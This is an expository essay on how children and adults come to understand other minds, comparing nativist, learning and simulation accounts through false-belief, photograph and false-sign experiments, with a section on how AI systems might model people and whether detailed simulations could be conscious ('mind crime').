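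Gopnik and Wellman's work gives a reason to reject the fourth premise. In the puppet experiment, four-year-olds inferred a hidden cause because no visible one could explain the movement. A child hardly needs electrons to predict anything she cares about, but she deals with people's beliefs all day and hears adults talk about what people think.

Leslie could answer that a hidden cause is not yet a belief. The children who looked behind the puppets were searching for an ordinary person or object. A belief is about something, and can be about chocolate in a basket that contains none. On Byrnes's view, a child could get this idea from her general ability to imagine situations that aren't real. But she would need that ability before she understood beliefs, and Leslie traces the understanding of pretence to the same inborn mechanism. The argument shows that a theory of general learning must explain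 where the idea of "aboutness" comes from, but it doesn't rule out such an explanation.

### The same concept from different experience

Nativists argue that if children built the concept of belief from experience, those raised in very different families and cultures should end up with different concepts, as they do with their ideas about the sun and stars. But the cross-cultural studies available to Scholl and Leslie suggested that children acquire much the same basic understanding of belief at about the same age.

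Adults in different cultures have different views about minds, including beliefs in witchcraft and karma. Scholl and Leslie regard these as differences in what people believe about minds, not in the concept of belief itself. Strickland and Jacob make a similar point about neuroscientists and evangelical preachers, who hold different theories of how the mind works but have the same basic ability to attribute beliefs and desires.

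The best reply is that children's experience doesn't differ in the ways that matter. Setting out the case for general learning, Baron-Cohen notes that every culture is full of people with faces and eyes who do things. A general learner would therefore reach similar conclusions everywhere. Gopnik and her colleague Andrew Meltzoff say that scientists also reach similar conclusions if they start with the same theory and see the same evidence in the same order. Scholl and Leslie object that such scientists agree only after long arguments, which children don't have. But when scientists disagree, it is usually because there is little evidence, whereas children see people act on their beliefs thousands of times.

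A real test would be to raise a child among beings whose minds worked quite differently from ours. Scholl and Leslie expect that the child would still develop the ordinary human concepts of mind, while Gopnik expects that the child would learn concepts suited to those beings just as easily. Nobody can run this experiment, and the two views lead to nearly the same predictions about ordinary human children.

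### What nativists say about experience

Nativism is compatible with some evidence that seems to count against it. For example, children with several siblings pass false-belief tasks a few months earlier than only children. Scholl and Leslie distinguish between effects on *when* an ability appears and effects on *what* appears. Vision has an innate basis, but it doesn't develop properly without visual input during a critical period. Siblings may similarly provide more of the social contact that triggers the mechanism, without changing the resulting concept.

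Nativists claim that only part of what adults know about minds is innate. Scholl and Leslie argue that theory of mind has a "specific innate basis", consisting of the concepts of belief, desire and pretence. People add to this basis throughout their lives, and some of what they add may take the form of ordinary theories. Westra, in *Talking about Minds*, stresses that modern nativists use innate mechanisms to explain how people learn, and have no reason to deny that they do.

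Westra also thinks nativists have relied too much on inhibition to explain failures on false-belief tasks. Deaf adults in Nicaragua whose sign language had no words for mental states failed such a task, although their self-control was presumably mature. Westra suggests that they, like three-year-olds, had the concept of belief but did not expect beliefs to be a topic of conversation. If Sally opens the cookie jar, people say that she wanted a cookie, but they don't add that she believed there were cookies in it, because that is too obvious to mention. Children therefore hear more about desires than about beliefs, and may take "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where must she look to find it?" Carruthers likewise argues that a child has to use theory of mind three times in a single task: to work out Sally's belief, to interpret the experimenter's question, and to compose an answer.

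These replies defend nativism but make it harder to test. If nativists can attribute every effect of experience to triggering or to the difficulty of conversation, no such effect can count against their theory. Scholl and Leslie recognise this problem, and they reject a more flexible version of their theory, in which experience would set a number of innate switches, partly because evidence could hardly disconfirm it. Their own version would be in doubt if people in some culture turned out to lack the concept of belief, or to have a very different one.

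### Damage that affects only theory of mind

If people understood minds with the same mechanism they use for everything else, whatever damaged one ability should damage the others too. Baron-Cohen describes a test in which Sally touches a box while Anne looks inside it, and the child is asked which of them knows what the box contains. Among children with a mental age above four, those with intellectual disabilities answered correctly, while autistic children chose Sally as often as Anne. Leslie (2000), in *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*, argues more generally that if children worked out a theory of mind by intelligence alone, the more able ones should do better.

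Baron-Cohen also cites people who do well on theory-of-mind tests despite other cognitive difficulties. Some have Tourette syndrome and trouble controlling their attention and impulses. Others have Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, and a low IQ.

These cases suggest that adults and older children have something specialised for thinking about minds, but Baron-Cohen acknowledges that the cases can't show whether it is innate or acquired. Experience could have produced the specialisation, as it does with reading. In a reply to Leslie, Ted Ruffman and Josef Perner mention the fusiform gyrus, a brain region known for recognising faces, which also becomes specialised for cars in car enthusiasts.

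### Simpler inborn parts

Baron-Cohen accepts that evolution contributes something specific to understanding people, but thinks that Leslie's mechanism may contain too much to be innate. His alternative, "minimalist innate modularity", has three simpler parts. An eye-direction detector draws an infant's attention to eyes, which lets her learn what a person's gaze reveals. An intentionality detector draws her attention to things that move like agents, from which she can learn about goals. A shared-attention mechanism combines the two so that she can tell whether she and someone else are attending to the same thing. Leslie's mechanism then either develops from shared attention or is triggered by it.

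John Morton and Mark Johnson propose even less inborn structure. In their account, infants have an inborn tendency to look at face-like patterns, and a second mechanism keeps them learning about those patterns. Eyes would attract attention only because they move more than any other part of the face.

Newborns prefer faces, which Baron-Cohen regards as strong evidence against a purely general learner, though he admits that such a learner might just prefer complex things to look at. He also predicted that newborns who are later found to be autistic would lack the preference, but nobody had tested this prediction at the time. The infant studies Leekam reviewed give it little support, though they did not test newborns.

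Stone and Gerrans go further in *What's domain-specific about theory of mind?* They argue that a child who has low-level systems for following gaze and sharing attention does not also need a theory-of-mind mechanism. General abilities can do the rest, including language, self-control and metarepresentation, which is the ability to think about a representation as a representation. On their account, autistic children have this general ability but apply it to poor social information, which is why they can do well on similar problems about photographs. By contrast, some patients with damage to the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, do equally badly on problems about beliefs and about other representations, as expected if one general system handles both.

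In *Modularity, Theory of Mind, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Adams defends a specialised mechanism by citing two students and a prize-winning mathematician, all diagnosed with Asperger syndrome. They did well on tests of physical reasoning and planning. But when they looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose words for what the people were thinking or feeling, all three scored more than one standard deviation below a comparison group's average. Gerrans and Stone blamed a difficulty in processing faces and gaze. Adams points out that all three could tell men's eyes from women's as well as anyone else, so they had no general problem with faces.

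The control task rules out a simple failure to see faces properly, but not the developmental part of Gerrans and Stone's account, which Adams criticises them for neglecting. A child who paid little attention to eyes might grow into an adult who sees them well but has never learned what they express. The test also asks people to name states of mind from a face, which is quite different from working out where Sally will look.

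### A fast system and a slow one

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, start from a different puzzle. Infants seem to track other people's false beliefs, and adults keep track of one another in fast conversation, yet in experiments reasoning about beliefs is slow and effortful even for adults. Innateness alone doesn't explain this, because if a single inborn system becomes more flexible as a child gains knowledge, memory and self-control, those same resources also make it slow.

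Apperly and Butterfill therefore propose two systems, by analogy with numbers. Infants of 14 months who see one, two or three objects go into a box tend to search for that many. When they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who have no time to count can judge at most three or four items exactly. Nothing in the nature of numbers explains this limit, so it must come from the system that infants and hurried adults use. Apperly and Butterfill call it a "signature limit" and look for similar limits in how people follow beliefs.

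The fast system they propose uses registration, a simpler notion than belief. A person *encounters* an object when it is within a certain region around her and nothing hides it. She *registers* the object at a place if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it somewhere else. An observer with no concept of belief can predict that Sally will go to the basket if the observer expects people to look for things where they register them.

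But registration connects only a person, an object and a place. It can't represent the thought that there is *no* chocolate in the basket, or the difference between two ways of seeing the same thing. People need the slow system for these. It represents beliefs as such, develops later and depends on language and self-control.

Low and colleagues review experiments that looked for these limits. In one, adults counted the dots they could see on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could, even though the figure's view was irrelevant to the task. In another study, this interference appeared only when people believed that the figure could see, which suggests that the figure does more than direct attention as an arrow would. When the task involved a numeral that looks like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other, the figure's view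 made no difference. People seem to track what someone sees automatically, but not how it looks to that person.

Another experiment used a robot that was blue on one side and red on the other. A man who liked blue saw a blue robot go into a box, and then saw a red one come out and enter a second box. It was the same robot, which had turned round out of his sight, so he should think the blue robot is still in the first box. Four-year-olds and most adults said he would reach into the first box, but their eyes went to the second, where the robot really was. The same people looked in the right place when the story was about an ordinary change of location.

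Defenders of a single system can argue that the robot story is harder to follow, so people have not finished reasoning when their eyes move. Low and colleagues report that adults still looked in the wrong place when the experimenters revealed both colours at the start, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. Defenders also cite experiments in which infants of 17 or 18 months appear to understand mistakes about identity. Low and colleagues think these infants may have been tracking what *types* of object were present.

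If there are two systems, an infant's success with a moved object is not enough to support Leslie's view, because the infant could succeed through registration and develop the concept of belief later. Low and colleagues cite evidence that children begin to understand mistakes about identity at around four, when they also start to pass the standard false-belief task. By that age they have had years of conversation from which to learn the concept of belief.

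## Using one's own mind as the model

Gopnik, Byrnes and Leslie disagree about where people get their knowledge of minds, but all think people use it to predict one another. Simulation theorists think people need much less of this knowledge, because they can use their own minds as models of other people's.

*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2017) sums up the idea that people use their own minds to model others: instead of storing information about what makes other people tick, "we just do the ticking for them." The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed this in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up soon afterwards.

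### How a simulation works

Suppose a friend sees Anne move Sally's chocolate from the basket to the box. To predict by simulation where Sally will look, the friend would:

1. Imagine being Sally, who wants her chocolate, put it in the basket and has seen nothing since.
2. Set aside her own knowledge that the chocolate is now in the box.
3. Let her own decision-making work on the imagined desire and belief. It runs "off-line", which means that it produces a pretend decision and no movement.
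4. Take the result, which is to look in the basket, and attribute it to Sally.

Someone who predicted Sally's action from a theory would need a principle such as "people who want something, and believe that an action will get it, tend to take that action". The friend doesn't need to know this principle, because her own decision-making already works that way. The Stanford entry compares these two methods with two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model plane and test it. The friend's method is like testing the model plane, except that she already has a model, which is her own mind.

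In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon describes a sprinter in a hundred-metre race who has a puddle in her path. People generally avoid puddles, but going round this one would slow her down. Gordon says he has no rule for such cases. He imagines wanting to stay dry and to run fast, and his prediction depends on the situation, including whether this is a practice run or the real thing. A theory would need a long list of exceptions to predict as well.

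Daniel Dennett objected to this method in 1987. He argued that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagines will depend on what he knows about bridges, and he asked why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other but don't resemble bridges. The method doesn't work for engines because a mechanic who imagines being an engine with a blocked fuel line has no inner process that responds to a lack of fuel as an engine does. The mechanic has to rely entirely on knowledge of engines. But the friend has an inner process that responds to wanting chocolate much as Sally's does.

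The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that the friend must then be assuming that people are alike, which is itself a small theory. Defenders answer that simulation works because people *are* alike, whether or not the simulator has thought about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows chemistry.

Simulation theorists disagree about what happens in the last step. Goldman thinks the friend looks inward, recognises her pretend state as a decision or a belief, and judges that Sally has the same one. This requires the concepts of decision and belief, so Leslie's question about where a child gets the concept of belief would still need an answer. Gordon thinks the friend can stay inside the imagined situation and ask where the chocolate is. From Sally's position the answer is "in the basket", so the friend can predict where Sally will look without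 using the concept of belief.

Simulation is also compatible with inverse planning, since an observer could test explanations of someone's behaviour by running them through her own planning. Gordon notes that Baker and colleagues accept that this account would fit their data as well as a theory of planning would.

### Evidence that people start from themselves

If people use their own minds as models, they should sometimes forget to adjust for differences and so attribute their own thoughts to others. Both adults and children often do this when they overestimate how much of their own knowledge other people share, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Saxe (2005) argues against the theory in *Against simulation*, but accepts that it easily explains this error.

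People project their preferences too. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60% of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would.

However, a general reasoner could produce a similar gap. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign, and every percentage seems equally likely to her. Her own answer is then a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, she should estimate that two-thirds of students would agree if she would agree herself, and one-third if she wouldn't. That is a gap of 33 percentage points, the same as in the experiment. Real students know a good deal about their peers, so they should give their own answer less weight. The result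 therefore suggests that people rely too heavily on themselves, but it doesn't show that they run a simulation.

Studies of emotion provide more direct evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* cites a survey by Goldman and Chandra Sripada of patients whose brain damage had weakened their experience of fear, disgust or anger. These patients had trouble recognising the same emotion in other people's faces, although they still understood what the emotion was. This is hard to explain if people recognise emotions by applying knowledge about them, because the patients still had that knowledge.

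But simulation doesn't seem to explain all recognition of emotion. People with Huntington's disease, a progressive brain disease, have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in faces. According to the Stanford entry, they can still recognise it from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use both simulation and knowledge. Recognising disgust in a face is very different from working out where Sally will look, though.

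### Errors that a simulation should not make

Saxe's main objection is that people make mistakes about others that their own minds would not produce. She compares these to a mistake people make about physics. When people draw the path of a rubber ring leaving a spiral waterslide, many continue the curve, though the ring would go straight. Someone who tested a small model of the slide might measure the landing point carelessly, but the errors would fall evenly on both sides. Errors that all go in one direction suggest that people are relying on a false theory.

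Predictions about people can show the same pattern. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this, and 26 of the 40 continued to the highest level. When Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 psychology students, none of them predicted that more than three people out of 100 would go that far.

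Short and Riggs reply that the students simulated the wrong situation. The students were calm and had time to reflect, while the participants were under pressure from a man in authority, and many were visibly distressed. So the students' own tendency to obey was never triggered. Simulation theorists explain another common error in the same way. Once people own a coffee mug, they demand more money for it than they had predicted. According to *Simulation Theory*, much research shows that people are bad at imagining themselves in a situation they are not in, even when they are predicting themselves.

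This reply is plausible for Milgram's experiment, but less so for a study of married couples that Saxe describes. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People took about as much credit for the good events as blame for the bad ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had used their own minds as the model, they would have expected their spouses to be even-handed too. They seem instead to have relied on a general belief that people are self-serving.

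An experiment with four-year-olds is also difficult for simulation theory. A child and an adult both see someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads and hide it in a bag, but only the child knows that the bead is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks the bead is, most children say red. A child who simulated the adult successfully would say that the adult doesn't know, and one who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say green. "Red" makes sense if the child believes that people who don't know something get it wrong. Short and Riggs think that simulation and a young child's limited processing capacity can together explain this answer too. But if simulation theorists can attribute any error to poor inputs or limited capacity, errors can't count against their theory.

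### Knowing how the other person differs

A simulation also needs suitable inputs, and these often require knowledge. To predict how a colleague will vote, a person may have to imagine voting with the colleague's opinions and loyalties, which she has to learn first. Gordon describes this as projection followed by correction. The simulator starts by assuming that the other person sees things as she does, and changes the assumption when the other person's behaviour doesn't fit.

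Some differences can't be imagined this way. Heal points out that knowing someone has taken a certain drug doesn't let an observer simulate its effects, because a drug changes the mind without giving it a reason for anything. The observer has to know what the drug does. Heal thinks simulation works for reasoning, where one thought makes sense of the next, and that people need theory for the rest. Many researchers now accept some mixture of the two, though according to the Stanford entry, the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes.

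### What mirror neurons support

In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw someone else do so. Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese suggested in 1998 that these "mirror neurons" might be a basis for simulation. Brain scans later showed similar overlaps in humans. For example, part of the insula, a region deep in the brain, is active both when people smell something foul and when they see a disgusted face.

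These findings show that perceiving an action or an emotion can activate some of what a person would use to produce it, but not that people understand what they see through this activity. The observer might instead recognise the intention first, and mirroring might then predict the next movement from it. According to the Stanford entry in 2017, nobody had tested whether disrupting the monkeys' mirror neurons affects their understanding of actions, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive. Gallagher adds in *Simulation trouble* that such an automatic response involves no pretending, and that nobody is using it as a model.

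Beliefs are harder still to mirror. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, gives the example of a man who goes to the gym, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. An observer can't see that he had forgotten the holiday, and forgetting doesn't feel like anything even to him. An observer might work out his mistake by deliberately imagining his situation, but mirror neurons wouldn't help.

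### Could an AI model people directly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses a version of simulation theory to argue that humans and AI systems may understand people in very different ways. In his essay *Sympathetic Minds*, on the website Read the Sequences, he claims that the brain is too complex for anyone to understand the way people understand gravity or a car. He thinks someone building a theory of brains from scratch would not come up with good hypotheses within a lifetime. In his view, humans can predict each other only because their brains are very similar, and each person can make their own brain behave like the other's. Yudkowsky calls this empathy and distinguishes it from sympathy, which is being pleased or hurt by what others feel.

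He then argues that an AI would not need empathy. It could use part of its computing power for a separate model of the person, built with whatever algorithms worked best, rather than use its own mind as the model. The separate model would be "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger."

Yudkowsky's claim about humans is the opposite of Byrnes's comparison with an engine, and it is too strong. Predicting Sally doesn't require a theory of her brain. Baker and colleagues' model of the student looking for lunch included nothing about his brain, yet it closely matched people's judgments. The errors Saxe describes also suggest that people do form general beliefs about minds, some of which are false.

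A better reason to think that humans benefit from having minds similar to those they model is that simulation builds in the assumption that people seek what they like. Someone who simulates Sally uses their own mind as the model, and they seek what they like, so they never have to consider Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanation that Sally dislikes chocolate and seeks it out anyway. People could also get this assumption from other sources, so the argument shows only that simulation would be an easy way to get it.

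The lunch model shows on a very small scale that direct modelling is possible for AI. The program has never been hungry, but it can infer what a hungry student wants because its designers built in the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. An AI without a humanlike mind would also need to get this assumption from somewhere, at least to infer what people want and not only predict what they will do.

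Even if an AI models people directly, it may simulate them. Yudkowsky suggests that it might create "a separate mind-instance" to simulate a human. The AI would then avoid using its own mind as the model, but the separate instance could work very much like a human mind.

The Stanford entry describes two definitions of mental simulation. Under the first, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it. The second also requires the simulator to produce the resembling state by reusing the kind of mechanism that normally produces such states. An AI system that learns to predict human behaviour in many new situations can't rely on remembering past cases, and might do best with a process that combines beliefs and desires roughly as people do. That would be simulation under the first definition. But accurate predictions don't prove that the system has such a process, because it could have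 learned a large collection of shortcuts instead.

A language model could also reuse one ability for the other, but in the opposite order from humans. According to simulation theorists, people predict others by reusing their own ability to make decisions. Developers usually train a language model to predict human writing before they train it to act as an assistant, so its way of acting is built on its way of predicting people. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that keeps its own mind separate from its models of humans fits a program designed that way, but it may not fit a system that learned to behave by learning how people behave.

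### When a model of a mind might be a mind

Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, while a very good one would simulate the air flowing over the wings. As the model improves, its calculations more closely resemble a plane in flight, but the model never flies. If an AI improves its model of a person in the same way, however, the model might eventually become conscious.

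Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) explains why this could happen without anyone intending it. To predict people accurately, an AI has to predict what they say about their own experience. The most accurate way to do this may be to reproduce the thinking that leads them to say it. If asked whether it was conscious, such a model would say yes, for much the same reason a human does. The model might be a person, though not necessarily the same person as the human it represents.

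Whether a detailed model of a person would itself be a person depends on what makes something a person. If consciousness depends only on carrying out the right process, a sufficiently detailed model would be conscious, just as a simulated calculator really adds. If it depends on the physical material, the model would not be conscious, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Philosophers have not settled which is true.

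The number of models makes the question more serious. An AI may test and discard many hypotheses about a single human. Yudkowsky worries that this could create millions or even trillions of people, who would die when the AI rejected the hypotheses.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it, with the result either "definitely not a person" or "might be a person". The test may block any number of harmless models, but it must never allow a model that is a person. A test that blocked everything would be safe but useless, since the AI could no longer model anything. Yudkowsky said that he had no useful test. Asking the AI to invent one doesn't avoid the problem, because it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anyone conscious.

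One way to build such a test would be to find something that every person must have, and conclude that any model without it is not a person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward) proposes three necessary conditions: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. Ward finds the evidence on whether today's AI systems meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". The conditions would also need careful definition, because a test that equated theory of mind with passing a false-belief task would exclude three-year-olds from personhood.

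The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for moral harm that an AI does inside its own computations, for instance by making a conscious simulation suffer and then deleting it. The term would cover harm to simulated people and animals, and to any part of an AI that turned out to be conscious. A nonperson predicate could correctly classify a detailed model of a dog in pain as not a person, but running the model might still be a mind crime.

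| Predictive model | Would a good nonperson predicate clear it? | Could running it be a mind crime? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule such as "people avoid puddles" | Yes | No |
| The Bayesian calculation about Harold, or the lunch model | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| A large network trained to predict what people write | Unclear | Unclear |
| A detailed simulation of a dog in pain | Yes | Yes, if the simulation can suffer |
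| A simulation that reproduces a particular person's thinking in detail | No | Yes, if it is conscious and the AI harms it |

An AI might try to avoid the last row by modelling a range of possible people at once, without modelling any one individual in full. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough. The AI would still be carrying out the calculations, and nobody knows whether a model with some parts left abstract could be conscious.

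*The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on Bostrom's website, recommends some caution in such unclear cases. In its example, two pest exterminators have sealed a building and then hear what may be a knock from inside. They would be reckless to release the gas just because the noise might have been the wind.

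## Whether beliefs are processed differently from photographs and signs

Photographs and signs, like beliefs, can differ from reality. A photograph may show a room before somebody moved the furniture, and a signpost may point away from the village it names. If people understand beliefs by general reasoning, as Byrnes claims, they should handle an old photograph or a wrong signpost in much the same way as Sally's belief about her chocolate. On Leslie's view, only the belief would engage the inborn mechanism, so some people should manage photographs and signs but not beliefs, and the brain should process beliefs in a different place. Simulation theorists should also expect people to handle beliefs differently, because a person can imagine being Sally and deciding where to look, but there is no decision to imagine for a photograph or signpost.

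Researchers have compared beliefs with photographs or signs in young children, autistic children, adult brains and, more recently, language models. The early results in people seemed to favour Leslie's account, but later ones are much less clear.

### Replacing the belief with a photograph

Zaitchik-Samet (1989) designed the original photograph task in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*. Some psychologists thought that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they misunderstand minds. On one such account, young children think of the mind as a container for facts, so they understand that someone can know or not know a fact, but not that someone can be wrong about it. Children who misunderstand minds in this way should do better if the story contains a picture instead of a belief.

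Each child began by taking a picture of a puppet with a Polaroid camera and watching it develop. In the test, Bert photographed a rubber duck on a bed, and Ernie then moved the duck to a bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked where the duck was in the picture. The right answer is the bed, but a child who reports where the duck is now will say the bathtub.

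Children found photographs no easier than beliefs. In the first experiment, only the five-year-olds did better than chance with photographs. In the second, four-year-olds gave the right answer 94% of the time for beliefs and 72% of the time for photographs. Forgetting can't explain their mistakes, because they had just told the experimenter correctly where the object was when the puppets took the picture. Zaitchik-Samet was surprised that photographs were no easier, since a child can hold or tear up a photograph but not a belief. She concluded that young children have a problem with representations in general, including beliefs.

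Leslie uses the same results to argue for an inborn mechanism. In each of five studies with closely matched tasks, typical children did slightly better with beliefs than with photographs, a pattern that would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A general learner should find photographs easier, because parents can point to them and talk about them. Leslie therefore thinks that something in the young brain makes up for the fact that beliefs can't be seen.

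But children may have trouble with photographs partly because they misunderstand the question. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues tested 36 three- and four-year-olds. About a third answered correctly about the photograph when they could look wherever they liked, and two-thirds did when the experimenter made them look at the back of it. Perner and colleagues suggest that children otherwise lose track of whether the question is about the scene in the picture or the one in front of them. In the false-belief task, making them look at the character who held the belief raised correct answers only from 28% to 33%. Photographs may therefore be easier than beliefs once the question is clear, as we would expect if children were using general reasoning for both.

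### Autistic children and the photograph task

The photograph task became important because of how autistic children performed on it. In the 1985 study that introduced Sally and Anne, 85% of typical four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome predicted that Sally would look in her basket. Only 20% of the autistic children did, although they averaged about 12 years old and had a mean IQ of 82, compared with 64 for the children with Down syndrome.

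These results don't show that autistic children have a problem with beliefs in particular. The children might have trouble remembering the story, ignoring the real location or imagining a situation that isn't real. The photograph task requires all the same abilities, so children with any of these difficulties should fail it too.

Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, found that autistic children could pass the photograph task while failing false-belief tasks. Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported the same pattern in 1992. Autistic children in their study were nearly perfect with photographs but did poorly with beliefs, while typical four-year-olds did slightly better with beliefs than with photographs. They then replaced the photograph with a map of a doll's house, on which a sticker marked where a doll had been before it moved. Autistic children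 again did better with the map than with beliefs.

This fits Leslie's model well. Reasoning about photographs, maps and beliefs requires the selection process, which has to override the true location, but only beliefs also require the theory-of-mind mechanism. A typical three-year-old would have a working mechanism and a weak selection process, and an autistic child would have the reverse. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, accepted that typical children's results might reflect a general understanding of representation, but cited autism as the clearest evidence for something specific to minds.

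### Why an old photograph isn't false

The argument depends on the photograph task and the false-belief task posing the same problem. Perner and colleagues deny that they do. The photograph of the duck on the bed still accurately records where the duck was after the duck is moved, whereas Sally's belief about where the chocolate is now is false. A child could therefore pass the photograph task by matching the picture to the earlier scene, without understanding that anything can misrepresent the world.

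*Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* found that autistic participants did as well as others with intellectual disabilities on tests of what photographs and models stand for, but worse on a false-belief task. The same objection applies here, because a good model of a room doesn't misrepresent the room either.

Perner and colleagues found two signs that children treat beliefs and photographs differently. First, a photo can be treated as a separate scene, so it makes sense to ask what is on Peter's shirt "in the photo". But when the experimenters asked what was on his shirt "in Mary's head", only 8% of answers were right, compared with 53% when they asked what Mary thinks. Second, if the belief and photograph tasks required the same understanding, the same children should pass both. In a group of 66 three- and four-year-olds, the correlation between the tasks was only 0.15, too small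 to distinguish from chance.

A false signpost is a closer match for Sally's belief, because both are wrong about the present. In the false-sign task, a signpost shows that an ice cream van is at the playground. The van then drives to the church, but nobody changes the sign. The experimenter asks, "Where does the signpost show that the ice cream van is?"

Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, gave 88 children aged three to six both kinds of task. They used a coloured plate instead of an arrow because children could have answered by looking where an arrow pointed. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.46. The table compares their results with those for photographs.

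| Tasks compared | Passed both | Passed only the belief task | Passed only the other task | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph (Perner and colleagues) | 21 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Belief and sign (Schidelko and colleagues) | 39 | 11 | 14 | 24 |

If the two abilities were unrelated, about half the children in each study would pass both tasks or fail both. The figure was 58% for photographs, only a little higher, and 72% for signs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sign study covered a wider range of ages. Six-year-olds do better than three-year-olds at almost everything, so a wider age range strengthens the correlation between almost any two tasks. However, Leekam reviews earlier studies in which the link between signs and beliefs remained strong after researchers controlled for age and performance with photographs.

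Training studies are better evidence than correlations, which could reflect something else, such as a child's command of language. According to Leekam, three- to five-year-olds who learn to solve either the sign task or the belief task can carry over what they learned to the other. Learning doesn't carry over between photographs and beliefs. One would expect this if children use a single idea, that something can be wrong about the world, for both signs and people.

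Children do treat questions about people differently in one way. Once they can pass false-belief tasks, many start to fail easier stories in which the character sees the object move and knows where it is. Of the 50 children in Schidelko and colleagues' study who passed both false-belief stories, 27 made a mistake in at least one of these true-belief stories. Children usually have less trouble with a sign that someone has updated, and 93% of the whole group answered that question correctly. Schidelko and colleagues' explanation is that adults rarely ask where a well-informed person will look, so the child suspects that the character must have missed something. The difference therefore seems to lie in what children expect from questions about people, which is compatible with their having a general understanding of what it is to be wrong.

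### Autistic children and false signs

Autistic children seem to have difficulty with false signs as well as false beliefs. In a study by Dermot Bowler and others, autistic ten-year-olds did as badly with a misleading signal as with a false belief. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, cite this result against the idea that autistic children have difficulty only with mental states. But the study's task required children to follow complicated language, which could also have caused their mistakes.

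Leekam and her colleague Iao therefore designed a version with very little language. It is based on a false-belief task that works like this:

1. A woman sees which of two boxes contains an object. The child doesn't.
2. The woman leaves, and someone swaps the boxes.
3. She returns and briefly puts a marker on the box she thinks contains the object.
4. The child has to find the object. Since the woman doesn't know about the swap, it must be in the box she didn't mark.

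In the sign version, an electric signpost replaces the woman. The children first learn that its arrow turns towards the box with the object. In the test, the arrow turns behind a screen and the signpost is then switched off. The experimenter swaps the boxes and lifts the screen, showing the arrow still pointing to the old position. The object must now be in the other box.

Typical children aged five to seven usually passed both versions. Typical children aged three to five and autistic children with a verbal age of four to ten usually failed both. The child never knows where the object is, so the failures can't come from an inability to ignore its real location. The autistic children also did well on separate tests of self-control and of holding several pieces of information in mind.

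The design has a weakness, since a child could solve either version without the idea of misrepresentation. The arrow and the marker both show where the object was before the swap, and the child could follow the boxes from there. The arrow would then be a kind of record, like the photograph. But children's results on these tasks closely matched their results on the ordinary spoken versions, where following the boxes doesn't help, so the two sets of tasks probably measure something in common.

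These results remove much of the support that the photograph task gave to Leslie's model. In that model, autistic children find photographs and maps easy because these are public objects, and understanding them doesn't require the theory-of-mind mechanism. A signpost is also a public object, so it should be easy too. The results are also a problem for Stone and Gerrans, who attribute the children's difficulty to poor social information rather than a general difficulty with representations, since an electric arrow provides no social information.

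Other evidence for a selective difficulty doesn't depend on photographs. Leslie and Uta Frith, for example, found that autistic children were perfect at judging what was in a person's line of sight but poor at judging what the person would know as a result. A child might have both this selective difficulty and a general one with misrepresentation. Some autistic people pass false-belief tasks, perhaps through compensation, so failing these tasks can't be common to all autistic people.

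### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

Brain imaging went through a similar change. In 2003, Saxe and the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher scanned adults while they read short stories. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) reproduces examples. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche. It is a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. The reader has to say what Emily thinks the car is. In a matching story, someone photographs an apple on a tree, and the wind blows the apple down before the film is developed. The reader has to say where the apple is in the photograph.

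Stories about beliefs produced more activity in the temporoparietal junction, especially on the right side of the brain. Saxe and Kanwisher proposed that the right junction represents thoughts and beliefs. In a later study by Saxe and Lindsey Powell, the right junction responded more to descriptions of what a person thought than to descriptions of the person's appearance or bodily sensations, so its activity isn't just a response to reading about people.

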